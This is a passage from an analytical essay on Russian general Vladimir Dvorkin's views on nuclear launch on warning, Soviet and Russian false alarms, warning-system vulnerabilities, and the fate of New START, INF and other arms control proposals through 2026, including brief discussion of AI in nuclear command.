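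If so, the loss of the satellites deprived Russia of an early alert and an independent check, but did not much reduce the time for the decision itself. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, similarly writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that adding satellites did little to change the time Soviet leaders had. Dvorkin expected a new satellite system to calculate some trajectories itself, but when a missile's flight takes 15 minutes, even good satellites cannot give leaders more time than that.

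Cartwright and Dvorkin believe that no sensible leader would launch after a warning of one missile or a handful. They worry instead about a false report of a massive attack. In his own article, Dvorkin adds that leaders may be sensible in calm times, but nobody can guarantee they will be when they must decide in minutes amid "militaristic frenzy". By 2019 he was also concerned that individual leaders were gaining power over institutions, even in democracies.

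The two generals asked both presidents to jointly renounce launch on warning and to stop practising it in military exercises. Neither side could verify the promise at first. Dvorkin cites as a precedent an earlier unverified agreement not to aim missiles at each other, which he says both countries trust. Once relations improved, the two countries could lower the readiness of their missiles in stages under New START and check each other's progress. Until then the missiles would be as ready to fire as before, so the first step would depend almost entirely on trust. Ending the practice launches might matter more than the promise, because crews that never rehearse a launch on warning would find it harder to carry out in ten minutes.

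### Can Russia afford to wait?

Dvorkin's case for waiting depends on his expectation that most of Russia's mobile ICBMs would survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military apparently expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

If the same share of today's 198 mobile launchers survived, Russia would have about 30 launchers with 84 warheads, plus whatever its submarines at sea could fire. The actual share would depend heavily on how many launchers had left their garrisons. Dvorkin's "most" may be too high, but his conclusion still holds if 84 warheads are enough to deter an attack.

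There are still reasons to keep the option of launching on warning. Russia's silo missiles carry about 530 warheads, and a government that waits may lose nearly all of them. If the United States knew that Russia would wait, it could plan to destroy the missiles in their silos. Podvig suggests that Russia may have written launch on warning into its doctrine partly to keep an attacker uncertain. Waiting also gives the attacker a chance to kill Russia's leaders before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union addressed this risk by building reserve command posts and a system called Perimeter, whose missiles could transmit a launch order directly to the silos.

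Soviet planners also found a compromise that is not among Dvorkin's three types of strike. From the early 1980s they prepared to launch from under attack, which meant waiting for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing while the attack continued. They strengthened the silos so that a missile could take off even after warheads had hit its neighbours. A false alarm cannot produce nuclear explosions, so this method avoids the error that Dvorkin fears most and still saves some of the silo missiles. But it leaves leaders very little time to decide how to respond to a real but limited attack.

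Dvorkin's two 2019 passages on Soviet times conflict. He claims that planners built the force for retaliation, but also concedes that launch on warning might once have been reasonable. Podvig's history supports the claim and counts against the concession. In the late 1960s a high-level commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating, and the Soviet Union rejected launch on warning. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and Soviet radars could not detect them early enough for launch on warning.

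Russia's official doctrine has since moved away from his advice. The 2020 version allowed Russia to use nuclear weapons if it had reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In 2024 the government added another ground for nuclear use, a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles. It did not specify that the attack must be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the command procedure has changed little, but says that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

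### How close have false alarms come to war?

In the Soviet system, a false alarm had to pass several barriers before it could lead to a launch. In peacetime the missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command that opened the channels for it. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. Podvig describes five errors in this system and its Russian successor.

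| Date | What went wrong | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | A malfunction sent the missile forces an order to go on combat alert | One of about thirty command centres obeyed |
| January 1978 | A radar commander showed a visiting official a simulated Chinese attack without telling his superiors | The alarm reached the General Staff; the early-warning command cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact |
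| March 1979 | A radar site processed the path of an American missile, used for calibration, as a real attack | The retaliatory procedure did not begin |
| September 1983 | Satellite software misread a signal in difficult lighting | The alarm apparently reached the General Staff; the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as false |
| January 1995 | Radar operators probably had not received Norway's notice of a scientific rocket launch | The news reached a command centre in Moscow; Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase, which Podvig doubts |

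Podvig finds no evidence that any of these errors led to the preliminary command. He thinks others would probably have recognized the alarm as false without Petrov, who is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack out of the blue, or with so few missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable.

Errors have therefore come less close to starting a war than popular accounts suggest, although the record is incomplete and consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. This does not weaken Dvorkin's case much, because he wants both countries to adopt the policy of waiting, which Podvig considers perhaps the most important safeguard.

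The crews also knew that their equipment often failed. Cartwright and Dvorkin say that computers have since made errors much rarer, which is good news, but it also makes each remaining alarm easier to believe. Suppose that a warning system detects every real attack. If *r* is the expected number of attacks a year and *f* the number of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is

*r* / (*r* + *f*).

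With invented figures of one attack in a thousand years and one false alarm a year, about one alarm in a thousand is real. If better computers reduce false alarms to one a century, the share of real alarms rises to 9%. If a crisis then makes an attack a hundred times more likely (*r* = 0.1), the share rises to 91%, and a leader who receives a false alarm during the crisis has good reason to believe it. Dvorkin is right to worry most about crises, even if the equipment has improved.

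### Cyberattack on the warning system

Dvorkin's March 2015 article mentioned errors, malfunctions and provocations, but not cyberattack. The joint article in April added that cyberwarfare had made false alerts more likely. Dvorkin used this point in his own work in December 2019, when he gave the growing vulnerability of information systems as a reason to rely on retaliation. He wanted early-warning systems to be used mainly to monitor missile and rocket launches around the world, including accidental and provocative ones.

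He discusses cyberattack most fully in a chapter he wrote with Arbatov and Petr Topychkanov, another Russian arms control specialist, for a Carnegie Endowment (2017) volume. They cover it only briefly, because secrecy prevents outsiders from saying anything "even remotely specific" about it. The three think that the systems that command nuclear forces are probably safe from hackers, since they are isolated and well protected, but that the radio links to early-warning satellites are more exposed. An attacker might cut those links or use them to send a false warning.

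Hypersonic gliders would make such a false warning more dangerous. Ground radars could not confirm in time that gliders were attacking, so a government that wanted to launch on warning would have to trust its satellites alone. This uncertainty is a better reason to fear hypersonic weapons than the disarming strike Dvorkin dismisses, because a few gliders would be enough to create it.

Common sense helped in 1983 because the faulty software showed Petrov only a few missiles on an ordinary night. A skilled attacker could also deceive people deliberately, by waiting for a crisis and simulating hundreds of missiles. But as long as leaders wait for radar confirmation, the attacker would have to fake the radar data too.

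The chapter says a great power is highly unlikely to interfere with another's warning systems, because this might cause a nuclear exchange. It considers terrorists, or rogue states in a crisis, more likely to do so. This is the weakest part of its argument. A great power might enter a rival's warning network to spy on it or to prepare for a conventional war, and the rival could not easily tell what the intruder intended. The chapter itself warns elsewhere against assuming that governments at war will foresee the effects of their actions. It proposes common rules for detecting cyberattacks and jointly identifying their source, which would be useful whoever the attacker was.

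In 2021 Dvorkin pointed to another weak spot, the ground stations that control satellites. A large cyberattack on them could disrupt a whole group of satellites without a physical attack on anything in orbit.

### From a conventional war to a nuclear one

The 2017 chapter is mainly about entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear weapons, sensors and command systems. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Non-Nuclear Weapons and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2017), which introduces a talk by Arbatov, this mixing means that a conventional attack may accidentally threaten a country's nuclear deterrent or look like preparation for a nuclear strike. For example, NATO might bomb a Russian radar because it helps direct air defences. If the radar also watches for ballistic missiles, Moscow would lose part of its nuclear warning in the middle of a war and might conclude that Washington is about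 to strike first.

The chapter criticizes Russian strategists for treating nuclear war as something a government would choose. It argues that a war between great powers is more likely to grow from a chain of military moves in which each side believes it is only defending itself. The three men say that neither side wanted war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, yet at several points only sheer luck saved the world. They accept that neither Russia nor the United States can disarm the other, but still think nuclear war is possible. Dvorkin's calculations about American cruise missiles therefore give Washington a reason not to plan a disarming strike, but they can't stop a conventional war from escalating.

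Russian ideas about "air-space war" add to this danger. Military writers use the term for a long campaign of air and missile strikes against Russia, modelled on the American-led wars against Yugoslavia and Iraq. In 2011 air-space defence was the largest item in Russia's ten-year arms programme, with about a fifth of the money. According to the chapter, the theorists never say whether this war would be nuclear. Russia's defences cannot stop the ballistic missiles that would be used in a nuclear war, and a conventional war would probably turn nuclear once weapons hit strategic forces and their command systems.

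Sergei Sukhanov, the chief designer at a company that develops Russia's strategic defences, admits that Russia could not protect the whole country from such a campaign. He proposes a limited nuclear strike to make the enemy stop, on a scale meant to avoid escalation. The chapter says that this logic is widely accepted in Russia, although the United States has neither the means nor the plans for the campaign that Russian strategists expect. A Russian government that expected such a campaign could mistake a smaller conventional attack for its beginning and use nuclear weapons first. The 2024 doctrine makes this more plausible because it lists a massive air attack among the conditions for nuclear use.

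Cruise missiles create a similar uncertainty. In 2021 Dvorkin noted that several types, including Russia's Kalibr, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and that outsiders cannot say how many are nuclear. A radar operator who sees one approaching cannot tell which warhead it carries.

### What has he said about AI?

Dvorkin does not mention AI in either of his 2015 articles on launch on warning, in his February 2019 paper or in his 2021 article. He may have discussed it in the newspaper columns he wrote on military doctrine and deterrence in 2019 and 2020, including one for *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye*, a Russian military weekly. In the February 2019 paper, he recommends talks on new technologies and names conventional, cyber, space and anti-satellite weapons, but not the robotic systems that worry Russian officials.

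The 2021 article's section on "autonomous nuclear-weapon systems" deals mainly with Poseidon and Burevestnik rather than with AI. Dvorkin opposes both weapons because he considers them useless and an obstacle to treaties. He does not ask whether a machine would choose their targets or decide to attack.

According to Podvig, Soviet officials discussed a mode of the Perimeter system in which a reserve command post would automatically order a launch after detecting nuclear explosions and losing contact with the leadership. They considered switching this mode on in a crisis and telling the enemy, to discourage a strike on Moscow. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way.

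Dvorkin's colleague Stefanovich does discuss AI directly, writing in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council that Russia uses or plans to use it to improve its missile-attack warning system, make the control of nuclear weapons more resilient, and help with logistics. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, lists dangers that other researchers see in such uses, including miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare. Miscalculation and speed are close to Dvorkin's worries about bad data and short decision times, but he has not made the connection himself. Better software might reduce false alarms further, but officers might also trust it more than Petrov trusted his satellites.

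According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments readily reject the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to ruling it out. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

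At the same meeting in Shenzhen, Putin joined them in a statement that began a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks. The statement set out no steps for managing those risks, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports no pledge about AI in it. Even a firm pledge of human control would not answer Dvorkin's main objection, because under launch on warning a human already makes the decision and has about ten minutes to do so.

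## What arms control does he propose, and how has it fared?

Dvorkin wants Russia and the United States to keep a verified treaty on strategic weapons and to cut their arsenals under it by roughly a quarter to a third. He would start with looser agreements where nobody can yet verify a treaty, as with nuclear cruise missiles and weapons in space. The two governments extended New START for five years in 2021, as he had advised. The treaty expired in February 2026, and they have not begun formal talks on a successor.

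### What satellites cannot count

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Dvorkin says such limits make a stable balance affordable, but he supports them mainly because the treaty gave each country information about the other's forces. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required 42 kinds of notification about the condition and movement of weapons. The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. He argues that without this information, each government overestimates the other's forces and spends heavily to match them.

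Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Under New START, an inspector could pick a missile at a base and check its warheads against the declared number. Dvorkin gives the example of the American force, in which a Trident II submarine missile usually carries four or five warheads but could carry perhaps 12, and a Minuteman III carries one but could carry three. The table applies these figures to round numbers of missiles, close to those the United States had under the treaty.

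| Missile | Number | Warheads, usual load | Warheads, full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Trident II | 240 | 960–1,200 | 2,880 |
| Total | 640 | 1,360–1,600 | 4,080 |

Without inspectors, a Russian planner has to guess whether the 640 American missiles carry 1,500 warheads or 4,000, because they would look the same in satellite images. The higher figure is a ceiling, since the United States would need about 2,500 extra warheads, probably more than it has in storage. With eight warheads on each Trident, the total would be 3,120, about twice the usual load. Inspections could not remove the capacity to add warheads, but they would show whether the United States had begun to use it.

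### A smaller treaty of the same kind

In 2019 Dvorkin proposed extending New START and then negotiating a limit of 1,000–1,200 warheads and 500–550 delivery vehicles for each country. The lower warhead figure is close to Barack Obama's 2013 offer to cut warheads to a third below the New START limit. Moscow responded sceptically to Obama's offer, saying in effect that New START had left no room for further bilateral cuts.

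Dvorkin's proposed limits would save money, but they would do little to meet his own requirement that each missile carry fewer warheads. New START allowed about 2.2 warheads per delivery vehicle, and the middle of his proposed range would allow about 2.1.

Both governments also want to negotiate about much more than strategic warheads. *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (Ivanov, Stepanova and colleagues, 2022) summarizes four online discussions between retired American and Russian generals, including Dvorkin. Nataliya Stepanova writes in her overview that Washington wanted to "deepen" arms control to cover all nuclear warheads, while Moscow wanted to "broaden" it to include non-nuclear systems. She suggests a single ceiling for strategic and non-strategic warheads, deployed or stored.

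Dvorkin explained in 2019 that such a ceiling would be hard to verify because many launchers for non-strategic weapons can also fire conventional ones, and the launchers are of many types and deployed in many places. His narrower treaty avoids this problem, but Washington has a reason to refuse it, because Russia has far more non-strategic weapons.

### The INF Treaty

Dvorkin considers the INF Treaty a fair trade because of the American weapons it eliminated, including the Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles that followed the terrain and were hard for Soviet air defences to detect. Russian critics complain that China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan kept the kind of missile that Moscow had to destroy. Dvorkin replies that Russia's ICBMs and air-launched cruise missiles can reach the same targets. If he is right, the end of the treaty added little to what Russia could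 already do, but it allowed the United States to again place missiles within minutes' flight of Moscow.

Before the treaty ended in 2019, each government accused the other of violating it. Dvorkin thinks that none of the alleged violations threatened either country's deterrent and that the treaty's verification commission could have settled the dispute. He blames the failure on a complete loss of trust. But overlooking small violations may encourage larger ones, and Washington would have had to overlook them while China, which was outside the treaty, built as many of these missiles as it liked. Dvorkin saw no prospect of bringing China in, because such missiles make up most of its arsenal.

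He warned that if new American missiles arrived in Europe and Russia answered with its own, the confrontation would be more dangerous than in the 1980s. Both countries have since moved towards such deployments. Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026), in *Стратегический обзор 2025*, recount that the United States ignored Russian offers of a mutual moratorium and prepared to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Germany and the Philippines. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at a Ukrainian factory; it did not carry a nuclear warhead. Russia gave up its moratorium in August 2025 and began preparing to station Oreshniks in Belarus. According to the yearbook's preface, the result could be much worse than the situation before 1987, because there is now a war in Ukraine.

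### Why not a treaty for every nuclear power?

Putin said in 2012 that all nuclear powers should join future cuts, because otherwise Russia and the United States would be "endlessly disarming themselves" while others built up their arms. China and the newer nuclear states have traditionally answered that Russia and the United States must first reduce their arsenals to the level of the other nuclear states, and that any agreement must also count bomber weapons and non-strategic weapons.

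Dvorkin calls the prospect of multilateral nuclear arms control "all but illusory". Even after another successful negotiation, he expected Russia and the United States to keep about 1,000 strategic warheads each, many times more than anyone else. Equal numbers would not solve the problem of verification either. If *n* countries inspected one another on New START's terms, they could carry out

18 × *n* × (*n* − 1)

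inspections a year. That is 36 for two countries, 360 for five and 1,296 for all nine nuclear-armed states. A joint inspectorate, like the one that monitors the ban on chemical weapons, would need far fewer, but it would have to learn how to inspect non-strategic weapons, with which nobody has much experience.

Arbatov also defends the bilateral approach. In *New Technologies and the Future of Arms Control System* (2020), he finds that the share of the world's nuclear weapons held by the United States and Russia has barely fallen, despite deep cuts. China's expansion has since weakened this argument. Stepanova mentions about 300 new Chinese silos, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Dvorkin wanted to leave the United States with roughly that many strategic warheads, so it would then face two rivals with arsenals about the size of its own.

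Dvorkin recommends that the nuclear powers hold gradual consultations on transparency and restraint rather than negotiate a multilateral treaty. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held such consultations since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Viktor Mizin, who works at the same IMEMO centre as Dvorkin, objects to informal measures in general. Mizin (2025) argues in *Будущее контроля над вооружениями* ("The future of arms control") that a new government can drop them even more easily than a ratified treaty, and that nobody can be sure what an oral agreement covered. The ABM and INF treaties were both ratified and still ended, so ratified treaties may be only slightly more durable. His point about precision is stronger, because inspectors need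 exact limits to check.

China's position may be softening a little. Before the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat the demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts first. On the same day, however, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000.

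### Should anyone have nuclear cruise missiles?

In 2021 Dvorkin proposed that all nuclear powers stop putting nuclear warheads on cruise missiles. He argues that these missiles have no useful role in any of the three kinds of massive strike. In a first strike, firing them from bombers before the ballistic missiles took off would spoil the surprise. In a launch on warning or a retaliatory strike, they would arrive after hundreds of nuclear explosions. A cruise missile needs nearly three hours to fly 2,500 kilometres, while a ballistic missile's whole flight takes half an hour at most. In his annex to the 2022 volume, he also doubts that the cruise missiles' guidance would still work over a devastated country.

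He cites New START as partial evidence, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many cruise missiles it carried. Another explanation for that rule is that arms controllers have long treated bombers leniently because slow weapons are poorly suited to a surprise attack on missile silos. By Dvorkin's own standard of strategic stability, a cruise missile's slowness should count in its favour.

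Dvorkin's better reason for a ban is the risk that a conventional missile will be mistaken for a nuclear one. But a ban would reduce this risk only if other countries believed that everyone was keeping to it. Crews can easily replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one, and Dvorkin concedes that the necessary inspections are not achievable in the foreseeable future. He would therefore begin with an agreement on transparency and confidence-building, though this would do little to reassure a radar operator who sees a missile approaching during a war.

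Several countries also rely on these weapons. Dvorkin hoped that the United States, Russia, Britain and France would set an example, but Britain officially has none to give up. France has about 50, the only nuclear weapons its aircraft carry. Pakistan's are meant mainly to deter India. Dvorkin would let Russian and American bombers keep nuclear bombs, but to drop them, a bomber has to fly through the air defences around its target, which long-range missiles let it avoid.

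The trend has been against Dvorkin's proposed ban. The United States was already planning a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines when he wrote. After Russia tested the Burevestnik, which the ban would have prohibited, in October 2025, Putin praised it as a weapon "that no other country possesses", in remarks reproduced in the PIR Center's *Nuclear Weapons*.

### A code of conduct for space

Dvorkin has worked on space weapons for many years, and in 2010 he and Arbatov edited a book about them, *Outer Space*, for the Carnegie Endowment. In 2019 he thought space weapons had a limited effect on strategic stability, because no orbital shield could stop a retaliatory strike. In 2021 he listed unregulated activity in space among three destabilizing factors. This is compatible with his earlier judgement because it concerns attacks on satellites that warn of missile launches, gather intelligence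 and carry orders.

Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 2008. Dvorkin says that the drafters understood only part of the danger. They did not cover weapons on land, at sea or in the air that can hit satellites, or attacks on the stations that control them. Because a treaty would need an elaborate system of monitoring, he suggests starting with a code of conduct for both governments and private organizations. It would prohibit

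- developing, testing or launching weapons in space against satellites or targets on Earth;
- developing or testing weapons on land, at sea or in the air against objects in space;
- interfering with the ground and sea stations that control satellites and relay their data.

He models his proposed code of conduct on the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles that 131 countries had joined. But a similar European proposal for space had already failed, and his would commit countries to more. They would find it difficult to tell whether a laboratory was developing a forbidden weapon, or who was behind a cyberattack on a control station.

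Missile defences also complicate a promise not to develop anti-satellite weapons, because some interceptors can already hit satellites in low orbits. Dvorkin would let countries use these interceptors by mutual agreement, for example to remove a dangerous object, so they would keep a weapon they had promised not to develop. A narrower ban on destroying satellites in tests would be easier to monitor, because other countries can track the debris. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test on 15 November 2021, two weeks before Dvorkin's article appeared. His first prohibition would also rule out Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

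### Talks about new technologies, including AI

In 2019 Dvorkin recommended regular talks on new technologies, with briefings for legislators in both countries. He wanted the two governments to understand what each other's programmes could do, and then to agree on practical steps to reduce the risks.

Dvorkin does mention AI in his 2022 annex, where he writes that some experts doubt nuclear deterrence will survive it, along with hypersonic weapons and constant surveillance from space. He expects deterrence to survive because countries will keep making their nuclear forces harder to find, better protected and quicker to respond. He doesn't say how AI might threaten those forces or which of these improvements would counter the threat. For instance, mobile launchers can be hard to find today because nobody can search enough satellite images, and AI could make that search possible.

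In her overview in the same volume, Stepanova advises against using AI to command nuclear weapons because AI is unpredictable. She takes sole responsibility for the text, so the advice can't be credited to Dvorkin. Bogdanov and colleagues say that AI does not lend itself to traditional arms control, but that governments could discuss where to limit it in nuclear command. This fits the kind of talks Dvorkin proposed. Inspectors who can count missiles would have trouble establishing what software a command centre runs.

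Washington and Moscow briefly tried such talks. After Joe Biden and Putin met in June 2021, their governments set up two working groups, one on future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The two governments met three times in the wider dialogue before Washington broke it off over the invasion of Ukraine.

### From extension to expiry

The treaty was extended for five years in 2021, as Dvorkin had asked, but the two countries had paused the inspections he valued in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to Mizin, American involvement in Ukraine had damaged the relationship, and Moscow would not separate nuclear arms control from the rest of it. A month later, Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported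 that Russia had stopped giving the United States information about its nuclear forces. Moscow then clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the balance. He did not offer to restore inspections, so each side would still have had to guess how many warheads the other's missiles carried. Trump rejected the offer, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement.

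The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that those six months passed without a negotiation. A source told the paper that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In October, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that contacts on arms control amounted to occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events (RIA Novosti, *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков*, 2026).

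At Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that their declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well. He added that it would be rash to treat stability as a matter of nuclear weapons alone, Kommersant reported.

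The United States wants arms control talks to include more countries, and Russia wants them to cover more kinds of weapons, so both have moved away from the limited bilateral treaty that Dvorkin considers achievable. The Arms Control Association suggests that, in the meantime, the five oldest nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Without inspectors, none of them could check whether the others were adding warheads.
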